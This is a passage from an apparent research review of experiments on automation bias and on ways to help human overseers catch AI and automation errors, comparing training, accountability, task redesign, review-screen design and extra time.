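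Being active may not be the whole explanation. A controller who has told an aircraft to climb knows that it will climb, whereas one who is monitoring has to work out what the pilot intends, so the passive controllers had less information as well as less to do. They were also monitoring pilots rather than a machine. Keeping controllers active by having them direct every aircraft also reduces the number each can handle.

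Handing the task back for a short time has fewer drawbacks. This is a form of *adaptive task allocation*, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during operation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in 1996 with the same joystick, fuel and engine-gauge tasks as the 1993 experiments. For the first 40 minutes, participants caught few of the failures of the automated gauge routine. Some of them then managed the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In one group everybody took over, and in another only those whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. When the automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over.

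During those ten minutes the operator was responsible for the gauges as well as the joystick, so if he neglected them he would make mistakes of his own. This probably interrupts the habit of checking less and less. But he was also practising how to spot a bad reading, so the manual period was partly refresher training. The experiment does not separate the two effects. It also ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it cannot show how often an organisation would have to repeat it.

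The operator has more to do while holding the extra task, and each change of control can cause confusion about who is doing what. The method also works only for tasks a person can do. An operator can read engine gauges for ten minutes but can't stand in for an AI system that answers thousands of customers at once.

Across the wider literature, the average benefit of adaptive automation is modest. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, found an average effect on safety and the handling of failures of about 0.30 (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). The effect on task performance was about 0.35. Hedges' *g* is interpreted much like the *d* used for safety training. If scores are normally distributed, a value of 0.30 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of the comparison group.

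This average provides little evidence about whether returning work to overseers helps them catch failures. Some comparison groups had fixed automation and others had none, so the average doesn't isolate the benefit over fixed automation. Many of the systems took work away from busy operators instead of giving it back to idle ones. The safety outcome also combines the detection of critical events with scores for *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

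In the meta-analysis, effects were largest when the operator's state, such as signs of overload, triggered the change, and smallest and least consistent when poor performance triggered it. Johnson suggests that people may see a switch after a mistake as a correction and trust the system less as a result.

An experiment that used brain activity as the trigger was less encouraging. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, had 40 students watch for failures in an automated system while they managed resources and did a tracking task. For half of the students, a computer switched the tracking between manual and automatic based on an index of engagement calculated from their brain waves. Each of the other students got the same sequence of switches as a partner in that group. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance,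 but students with a high potential for complacency had better situation awareness when their own brain activity controlled the switches.

In a second experiment, participants pressed a button whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. They managed the resources worse and reported a higher workload than partners who received the same periods of automatic tracking without asking for them.

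Neither experiment is evidence against the 1996 result. Both groups in each experiment had the same number of switches, so the experiments compared who or what timed them, and the task being switched was tracking, not the one with the failures. But the second experiment shows a drawback of letting overseers decide when to take over, because making that decision is an extra task.

### Letting the machine do less

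The *level of automation* is how much of a task the machine does. An aid may only present data, or it may interpret the data, recommend an action or carry the action out. At a lower level, the overseer has to do more of the reasoning and so is more likely to come across facts that don't fit.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave airline pilots different versions of a tool for rerouting flights around bad weather. In the least automated version, the pilot sketched a route and the computer worked out its consequences, while in the most automated version the computer proposed a route. Pilots who received a proposal tended to explore fewer alternatives, and when the proposal was poor, they were more likely to choose a poor route.

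Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two cockpit displays for dealing with ice in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Ice on an aircraft's wing requires a different response from ice on its tail. A *status display* showed the pilot where the ice was, and a *command display* showed the pilot what to do about it. Pilots did better with either display than with none when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong, particularly with the command display.

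That difference has not proved reliable, however. A follow-up experiment on in-flight icing did not reproduce the advantage of the status display. In the AutoCAMS experiment, operators whose aids did more than diagnose were not significantly more likely to follow a false diagnosis.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, provides the best overall evidence. The more the automation did, the better people performed and the lower their workload was while it worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. These losses were most likely once the automation selected actions rather than only interpreting information. On this evidence, a doctor should cope better with an error by software that marks a suspicious area on a scan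 than with an error by software that recommends a treatment.

Lowering the level therefore has a cost every time the machine is right. Suppose that a less automated aid reduces the overseer's accuracy by *b* percentage points when the machine is right and raises it by *h* points when the machine is wrong. If *f* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the change improves overall accuracy only when *hf* is greater than *b*(1 − *f*), which means

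*f* > *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If *b* is 5 points and *h* is 30, the change is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than 14% of the time. Most organisations would not use a machine with that error rate for important work. But if accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as a mistake on a case where the machine was right, *h* is multiplied by ten and the threshold falls to about 1.6%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same meta-analysis can support a low level of automation for a reactor and a high one for sorting invoices.

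### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Overseers can think independently and still benefit from the machine's advice if they see it after making their own judgment. In many public bodies, they see the advice first. Prison officials in Catalonia, for example, see how a system called RisCanvi rates an inmate's risk of reoffending, and then confirm or change the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the officials disagree with RisCanvi 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend. The rating may act as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

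Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments to test the effect of judging a case before or after seeing an AI's rating. In the first, 150 people from Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave their own judgement (high, medium or low) and then saw the AI's rating, which they could confirm or modify. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's rating and then gave their own judgement.

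| Share of participants who were correct | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the AI's rating on screen, AI wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The people who judged first did so before seeing the wrong rating, so the gap between their accuracy (66.2%) and the other group's (36.8%) shows how much damage the rating did, rather than how well judging first protects against it. Once they saw the rating, only 43.2% made the correct decision, which was not significantly more than in the other group.

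Only 10 of the people who judged first and 15 of those who saw the AI's rating first adopted its wrong answer. There were only three possible answers, so the other 32 and 35 people in these groups, respectively, who got the case wrong must have chosen "medium". The wrong rating mostly made people hedge, and counting only the people who adopted the AI's answer would leave out this error.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases, and the researchers kept only the witness statements that pointed most clearly to a verdict. When the statements suggested innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating gave an average of 18.1, and those who had seen it gave 28.2. When the statements suggested guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The AI's errors moved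 judgements by about ten points even in these easy cases. Judging first again did not protect people's decisions once they saw the wrong rating. About 31% of those who judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with about 30% of the others.

People who judge before seeing the machine's rating also lose its help when it is right. If each person's answers in the first experiment's two correct cases were independent, seeing the correct rating raised accuracy per case from about 59% to 79%. Seeing the wrong rating lowered it from 66% to 37%. At these rates, if the machine were wrong one time in three, people would be right about 65% of the time after seeing its rating and about 62% of the time without it. In the second experiment, correct ratings gave no significant benefit, so the true loss of accuracy from judging without them may be small.

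These results suggest that an early judgement is useful mainly if the organisation keeps it. The judgement loses much of its independence if the overseer can revise it freely after seeing the machine's answer. If the software stores the original, someone else can review any disagreement. Agudo and colleagues recommend that the human judge first, the AI give a second opinion and a third party settle differences, but they did not test this arrangement. Another limitation is that their participants were members of the public with no experience of the work and nothing at stake.

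Other experiments have had better results. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Green and Chen (2019) in which people estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to commit to an answer first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. The researchers call these obstacles *cognitive forcing* because they are meant to make people think instead of accepting suggestions automatically. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing them immediately, but did not eliminate it.

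Agudo and colleagues may have found no drop in agreement partly because few participants agreed with the wrong ratings in any condition, which left little room for improvement.

Participants in the carbohydrate experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. An overseer who has to enter a judgement before every AI output, all year, may start typing whatever is quickest, and the rule would then stop producing independent judgement. These experiments were too short to show whether this happens.

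### Showing evidence and withholding the verdict

A machine can also help by finding information and leaving the conclusion to the overseer. In the most detailed test of this, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted sources, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time.

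The researchers first changed which sentences people had to judge. On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People judged few of the sentences that the AI handled well, and had no reason to get used to agreeing with it.

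Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then judged the difficult sentences with different parts of the fact-checker's output on screen. The only version that helped significantly overall showed search results and quotations from the sources, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

When the AI fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people shown the evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score caused the same problem.

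A verdict on its own did not significantly increase errors. That is surprising if the verdict itself misleads people, and reasons and scores may make a wrong verdict more persuasive. But the groups were too small to reliably detect a moderate effect, so the result does not show that a verdict alone is safe.

The paper's figures also leave some uncertainty about how much the evidence helped. Overall accuracy on the difficult sentences was 73.3% with the evidence and, according to the paper, 69.3% without help. But the separate figures for unaided people imply an average of about 67.4%, given how often the AI was right. The gain was therefore between four and six percentage points. In a further round, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings per sentence from people with the evidence and used the majority verdict. This raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, significantly above the 89.3%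 with unaided people.

The benefit disappeared as people became more experienced. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer improved judgements of the difficult sentences. People now did significantly worse with the full output and a confidence score than with no help. Practice probably explains the rise, although the raters who took part later may also have been the better ones. An organisation that redesigns a review screen for beginners should therefore test it again once its staff have learned the job.

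Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, extended this work to a wider set of problems, including long texts, expert-level questions and the detection of deception. They looked most closely at questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Unaided people answered 28.4% of these correctly and the model 37.7%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, they scored 38.3%.

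About two-thirds of this gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but correct suggestions should help more than wrong ones even if people use them sensibly. When the model was wrong, people shown the two answers also did no worse than unaided people, whereas people shown the full output in the fact-checking study did. The researchers' review of individual responses is better evidence of over-reliance, because participants tended to fix on the model's first suggestion and discount the second even when the second was right.

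The researchers also tried having the model split each question into subtasks, about nine on average. The model sent people the subtasks in which it had low confidence, about a fifth of the total, and then combined all the answers. This did not produce the same imbalance between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks, so the result can't establish that hiding those answers made the difference.

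Results varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that needed a web search. It fell by nearly 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and did not change on any of the three sets about deception. In the deception tasks, the model created subtasks about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, instead of about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Someone who checks only the parts that a machine selects can miss a problem it left out, which is a serious weakness if the overseer is there to catch the machine misbehaving.

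### Holding the overseer to account

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify what they did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*. Their 181 participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report an event and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Some participants were accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or their tracking (keeping a marker on target).

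Participants held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those held accountable for speed or tracking did not. The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people are accountable for. A company that judges its reviewers by how many AI outputs they clear in an hour is holding them accountable for speed.

Another possible explanation for the result is that telling people they will have to justify their accuracy also tells them that accuracy is the goal. They might have checked more if the researchers had set that goal without asking for any justification. Similarly, a participant who must answer for tracking learns that tracking matters most, and gives it attention that the automated aid would otherwise have had. This accounts well for the differences between accuracy, speed and tracking. It is less convincing for overall performance,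 because people who must justify that are not told to put any one task first.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving two groups the same goal and telling only one of them that they will have to justify their decisions. The result would matter in practice because setting a goal takes almost no effort and can be part of a briefing, while real accountability requires somebody to review the overseer's decisions and ask about them.

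Professionals may react differently from participants in a laboratory. In a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick, accountability imposed by the researchers did not reduce errors, perhaps because pilots already answer for their flying every day. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But careful pilots might both feel more accountable and check more, so this does not show that feeling accountable causes better checking.

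An overseer who is held accountable only for the wrong outputs he lets through has good reason to reject anything doubtful, including many outputs that are right. He would therefore need to answer for wrongful rejections as well. Accountability can only improve decisions that the overseer is able to make well. If he has too little time or information to check outputs, he can expect blame for errors he had no way to catch.

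### Oversight as a job

The findings so far are mostly measured effects on errors or accuracy. Researchers have also begun to ask overseers what the work is like. Their answers can identify reasons people might stop paying attention, but do not show that changing the job would help them catch more errors.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three people who had backgrounds in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exam exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that let them use their judgement, such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

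In discussions after the short exercise, participants said they wanted to know exactly what their role and responsibilities were and how the AI had reached its decisions. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully and exchange views with other overseers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations must define overseers' tasks and responsibilities, but it offers a conceptual framework and does not test whether doing so reduces errors.

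A longer study followed people who did this work as part of their job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

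The tutors were mostly satisfied with their autonomy and found the amount of work manageable, but they complained that the work was repetitive and that they could not see whether their feedback changed anything. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", and that the time itself was not the problem. This suggests that giving these tutors fewer conversations would not have solved the problem, although fewer cases might well help an overseer who has hundreds a day.

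They were also unsure what they were supposed to be looking for. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. This complaint bears more directly on errors than the others do, because overseers without a shared standard will correct the AI in contradictory ways, however attentive they are.

In the ninth week, the researchers changed the review software. Tutors could now choose conversations by criteria such as length, save some for later, discuss them with each other, send messages to students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions using what the tutors had written. In the second workshop, tutors valued being able to choose and share conversations, and all but one rated their sense of mastery higher than before. But they still could not tell whether their routine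 feedback had any effect, and all but one rated their connection with other people the same as before or lower.

The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it cannot show that the software caused these changes in ratings. The approaching end of term could also have affected the ratings, as could the six more weeks of experience the tutors had by the second workshop. The researchers did not measure whether the tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes.

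Letting overseers choose their cases could even make error detection worse. Tutors liked the filter because it led them to more interesting conversations, but an AI system can also make mistakes in dull ones. An organisation could let overseers choose some cases and assign the rest at random. Overseers would keep some of the variety they wanted, and the random cases would still give a fair estimate of how often the system goes wrong.

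## Experiments that test training and redesign side by side

Most of the studies so far tested either training or a change to the job. They don't show which helps more, because their tasks and measures differed. A few experiments have varied both training and another intervention, and redesign had less of an advantage in these than the hierarchy of controls would suggest. In the most informative one, a briefing about automation bias reduced commission errors, while a second person and an on-screen reminder made no measurable difference.

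### Why results from separate studies cannot be ranked

In the 1993 flight-simulation experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored far better when they had no manual tasks. Puppart and Aru's text about ChatGPT did not significantly reduce students' reliance on wrong advice. These two results alone don't show that redesign works better than training, because the tasks differed. People in the flight simulation only had to see that a gauge was out of range. The students had to solve a maths puzzle to know that the advice was wrong, and taking away their other work would not have solved it for them.

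The measures also differed in strength. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed all competing duties, which few employers could do, while Puppart and Aru's students read one text. A fairer comparison would match the text with the removal of one small duty, or the removal of all competing duties with a long course.

Failure rates vary too, and training or redesign that works well when the automation fails every few minutes may do less in a workplace where failures are rare. The improvement an experiment can show also depends on how many failures people catch at the start, since those who catch 33% can improve by 67 percentage points but those who catch 90% can improve by only 10.

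Outcomes differ as well, since some researchers count the errors people catch and others count the readings they open. Converting the results to a standardised difference, such as the *d* used for safety training, does not help much. Suppose a course and a redesign, tested in separate experiments, each prevent one error per person. If the standard deviation is 2 errors in the course's experiment and 0.5 in the redesign's, the course gets a *d* of 0.5 and the redesign a *d* of 2.0. The redesign would look four times as good only because the number of errors varied less among its participants.

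Researchers can avoid most of these problems with a *factorial experiment*, in which they randomly assign people to groups that cover every combination of the measures. To test a briefing and a second person, they would need four groups: one with neither, one with only the briefing, one with only the second person, and one with both. Everyone would do the same task and face the same failures. The results could also show whether the briefing works better when there is a second person.

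### A briefing, a prompt and a second person

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment of this kind. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the method and figures in more detail. In the experiment, 144 students did a simple flight simulation, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, press a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and respond when a gauge went into its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and told them what to do.

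The aid failed to announce six events, allowing omission errors, and gave six wrong directives, allowing commission errors. For example, it announced that a gauge was in the red when it was not. The researchers told all the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the gauges and map were always right.

They gave the students one of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
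|---|---|
| Students could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Students must check every directive | 3.31 |
| Students must check every directive, and learned about automation bias, the two errors it causes and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

For half of the crews, the aid added the word "Verify" to each directive. The three sets of instructions, two displays, and crews of one or two people made twelve combinations.

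Students who learned about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong directives than those who received the ordinary instructions. The "Verify" prompt and the second person made no significant difference. Training was the only measure that worked, which is the reverse of what the hierarchy of controls would predict. However, neither alternative was a strong redesign. The prompt appeared whether the directive was right or wrong, so students couldn't use it to decide which directives to doubt, and they could easily have stopped noticing it.

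Skitka reports that students who learned about automation bias did significantly better than both of the other groups. If the three groups were equal in size, the averages and standard deviations in her report support only the comparison with the ordinary instructions. The other gap, between 3.31 and 2.59, is small enough to be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether explaining automation bias added anything to the order to check. The order alone did not significantly improve performance either, so the safest conclusion is that the order and the explanation together helped.

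No measure significantly reduced omission errors. Crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, and about half the crews missed none. This is weak evidence against the briefing, because even if it had cut omission errors by a third, as it did commission errors, an experiment with groups this size would have failed to detect the improvement about seven times in ten.

Even so, a briefing might do less for omission errors. A directive from the aid prompts the student to remember the lesson and look at the gauge. Without one, the student has to keep checking the gauges while steering. Removing competing work can free the attention this takes, but knowing about omission errors doesn't.

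Skitka's report does not give the number of correct directives that students ignored. The briefing could have made them more suspicious of the aid in general, as the text about ChatGPT seems to have done to Puppart and Aru's students. That is less likely here because a student who looked at the right gauge would have had no reason to reject a correct directive.

### Why the second person did not help

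Two people should catch more errors than one if each looks independently. The crews missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If each member of a pair independently had that chance of missing an event, both would miss it only about 10% of the time, and pairs would average about 0.6 omission errors instead of 1.85. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected such a drop.

However, the researchers also gave the second person 75 multiplication problems to do while monitoring the simulation, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The result therefore shows little about a second person who only monitors.

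The two people in each pair were also far from independent. They watched the same display and received the same messages from the same aid, so a wrong directive could mislead both at once. Each could also assume that the other was watching and make less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when detecting brief flashes on a screen.

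Adding a second person gives an organisation two independent checks only if each person reaches a conclusion before hearing the other's. Skitka's experiment did not test that arrangement.

### Taking the aid away

The same NASA report includes an experiment on a more drastic change to the job, removing the aid. Eighty students did the flight tasks over eight sessions, half with the aid and half without it. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The students without the aid also had no directives to follow, so they could not make commission errors. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, close to the figure for students with ordinary instructions in the crew experiment.

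Removing the aid therefore prevented far more of both errors than the briefing did, but it also took away the help students got when the aid was right. On those 88 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 83.0 and students without it to 71.9. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with 88.7 correct responses to 83.7. An organisation that looked only at omission and commission errors would remove the aid and make more mistakes overall. Removing it could still be right if missed failures did much more harm than ordinary slips.

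The experiment also suggests why a briefing might reduce commission errors. Students who thought the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events (0.44). Those who thought it often gave wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. A briefing could plausibly change these beliefs. But the researchers asked about them after the session, when students who had relied heavily on the aid may have adjusted their answers to match their behavior.

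### Professional crews

Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, tested professional aircrews in a more realistic cockpit. They too tried training about automation bias and on-screen prompts to verify. Neither had any effect, and automation bias persisted. The best predictors of pilots' performance were their performance on a control flight and the importance of the event.

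Mosier and colleagues compared their crews with solo performers, but according to Skitka, the simulation had only two-person crews. The comparison therefore relies on earlier experiments on different people. It suggests that adding a second pilot does not remove automation bias, but it can't show whether a second pilot reduces it.

The crews also showed what Mosier and colleagues call phantom memory, an error that earlier research had found in single pilots. After a false warning of an engine fire, pilots remembered signs of a fire that had not been there. Some AutoCAMS operators misreported a reading in a similar way. A second pilot may not correct the first one's memory, because a pilot who has accepted the same warning may be no more likely to notice that the other signs of a fire are missing.

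Several things could explain why training helped students but not pilots. Pilots learn to cross-check instruments early in their careers, so a briefing may tell them little new. Their habits may also be harder to change than those of students who have just learned a task. In an earlier study, accountability imposed by researchers also failed to reduce pilots' errors. The difference may also be partly due to chance, because a study of professional crews can easily be too small to detect a modest improvement.

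These two experiments help settle a disagreement between later accounts. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training cannot prevent automation bias. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, write that students who learned about automation bias in the crew experiment performed better than the others. Those students did make fewer commission errors, but Kupfer and colleagues do not mention that omission errors did not fall significantly.

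The student results support the narrower reading of the review's conclusion, that training cannot eliminate automation bias but may reduce it. Students who learned about automation bias followed 43% of wrong directives, compared with 64% for those given ordinary instructions. That rate is still high, and the professional crews did not improve at all. The crew experiments also give no reason to prefer the redesigns they tested. A prompt did no better than a briefing in either experiment, and a second person did worse in the one experiment that could compare crews with people working alone.

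### Warning people who select job applicants

Kupfer and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on a task closer to current uses of AI. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for a job as head of marketing, and then five of ten for one running a psychosocial facility. A dashboard rated the applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes for each job. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the system had not recognised an academic title.

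To find these errors, participants had to click past the overview to pages about each applicant. The researchers compared three sets of instructions. A control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems make errors, and that they should check all relevant information. The third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning.

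The researchers also varied the display. Half of the participants saw one overall percentage for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. If a single score discourages people from looking further, separate ratings should lead to more checking.

The warning about errors increased some forms of checking. When choosing a head of marketing, people who had read it opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages about applicants' qualifications and personality, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 in the control group. Most other measures of checking were also higher after the warning, but not significantly. The group that read about its legal responsibility did not check significantly more than the control group.

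None of this led to better choices:

| Instructions | Suitable applicants chosen for the first job, out of five | Suitable applicants chosen for the second job, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| How the dashboard works | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Legal responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The differences between groups were not significant for either job. Every group averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement, and Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that the task was rather simple. The extra checking for the second job may also have been in the wrong place, because a general warning does not specify where to look. Checking was significantly higher only on the chatbot transcripts, while the planted errors were visible on other pages.

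People who opened more of the relevant pages chose more suitable applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. But making people open more pages might not improve their choices, because those who check more on their own initiative may also understand job requirements better.

Participants who had read the warning rated their own decisions higher than the control group rated theirs (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). Two of the four questions used for this rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked. The score therefore partly measures effort, and an employer could misread it as evidence that the warning had improved hiring.

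The display made little difference. People who saw one overall score spent less time on the overview, but they did not check less elsewhere or choose worse applicants. Kupfer and colleagues recommend both warning people about errors and showing them more detailed ratings to improve decisions. Their results support using the warning to increase some kinds of checking, but do not show that either measure improves decisions.

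### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Driving researchers test whether instruction helps when technology also monitors the driver. Many cars with automated steering and speed control have an *attention monitoring system*, which alerts drivers who seem to have stopped paying attention. The system works whether or not the driver remembers their training, so it could make training unnecessary.

DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, found that training could still help. They compared three groups in a driving simulator, all of which had the monitoring system. One group had no training, one learned about situations the automation could not handle, and one had training that focused on the driver's responsibility. Responsibility training improved behaviour, while training about limitations did not. Training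 had additional benefits in events that it had covered.

Every driver had the monitoring system, so the experiment cannot show how much the system helped, or whether training would do more or less without it. It shows only that monitoring does not make all training redundant. That result is useful because existing driver training generally concentrates on the limitations of the automation, as DeGuzman (2023) notes in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*.

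Responsibility training helped these drivers, but Kupfer and colleagues' message about responsibility did not make people check job applicants more carefully. The job selectors read only a few sentences about data protection law, whereas driver training can cover what responsibility means in practice, such as watching the road while the car is steering well. Drivers are also at personal risk if the automation fails. Similarly, information about errors increased checking on the dashboard, but lessons about limitations did not help drivers. The topic of a course is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work in another job.

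Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied how to keep drivers ready to step in when automation is highly reliable but not perfect. They ran three experiments on a test track with 106 drivers. Some drivers crashed even though they had received instructions and reminders, had their hands on the wheel, and were looking at the object ahead.

The instructions and reminders might have prevented other crashes, but these crashes show a limit to any measure that only affects where drivers look. The drivers could see the object but wrongly predicted what would happen next. A driver who expects the car to brake has no reason to brake, and may realize too late that it won't.

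A driver may correctly recognise a stationary car and still misjudge whether the automation will deal with it. This differs from the error the AutoCAMS operators seem to have made, which was to look at a reading without taking it in. An eye-tracking camera cannot detect the driver's misjudgement. Training would have to change what the driver expects from the car, and a redesign would have to leave no doubt about who is supposed to act.

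### When more time helps and when training does

None of these experiments compared training with giving overseers more time, which is a common choice for organisations that use people to review AI outputs. A simple model, invented here as an illustration, shows what the choice depends on. An overseer receives *N* outputs, of which a share *e* are wrong. He has *T* minutes, each check takes *v* minutes, and he recognises a share *d* of the errors in the outputs he checks. The share of outputs he can check is

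*f* = min(1, *T* / (*Nv*))

and the number of errors he misses is

*Ne*(1 − *fd*)

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 outputs, of which four (2%) are wrong. He has 240 minutes and each check takes three, so he can check 80 outputs, or 40%. He recognises 70% of the errors in the outputs he checks. Training might raise that rate to 90%, while removing other duties might double his checking time.

| Measure | Share checked | Detection rate | Errors missed |
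|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% | 2.88 |
| Training | 40% | 90% | 2.56 |
| Twice the time | 80% | 70% | 1.76 |
| Both | 80% | 90% | 1.12 |

More time helps more than training here because, on average, 2.4 of the four errors are in outputs the overseer never opens, where even perfect detection could not stop them. Training also prevents more errors when he has more time. It prevents 0.32 errors when he checks 40% of the outputs and 0.64 when he checks 80%, because he applies his improved skill to twice as many.

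If he had only 80 outputs to review, he could check them all and would miss 0.48 of the 1.6 errors. More time would make no difference in this model, but raising his detection rate to 90% would cut the missed errors to 0.16. In general, the number of errors caught is proportional to *f* × *d*, so the lower of the two has more room to improve. More time would probably have done little for the AutoCAMS operators who opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

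The comparison can change again if we count the hours each option takes. Suppose 200 such outputs arrive every week for 50 weeks. Doubling the overseer's time takes 200 extra hours and stops 56 errors, or one for every 3.6 hours. An eight-hour course stops 16 errors if its effect lasts all year, or one for every half-hour. The course prevents fewer errors in total but more per hour, an advantage that would largely disappear if its benefit wore off after a month.

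The model separates training from time, but in practice training can raise *f* as well as *d*. If the overseer learns to do a check in two minutes instead of three, he can check 60% of the outputs and will miss 2.32 errors, fewer than if training had raised his detection rate to 90%. If he instead learns which outputs are most likely to be wrong, and the 40% he checks contain 70% of the errors, he will miss 2.04.

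Time pressure can lower *d*. A manager might tell the overseer to check all 200 outputs in the original 240 minutes, which leaves 72 seconds for each and raises *f* from 40% to 100%. But if haste reduces his detection rate from 70% to 28%, he catches no more errors than when he checked 80 outputs properly, and below 28% he catches fewer. In either case, a log of completed checks would show an increase from 80 to 200.

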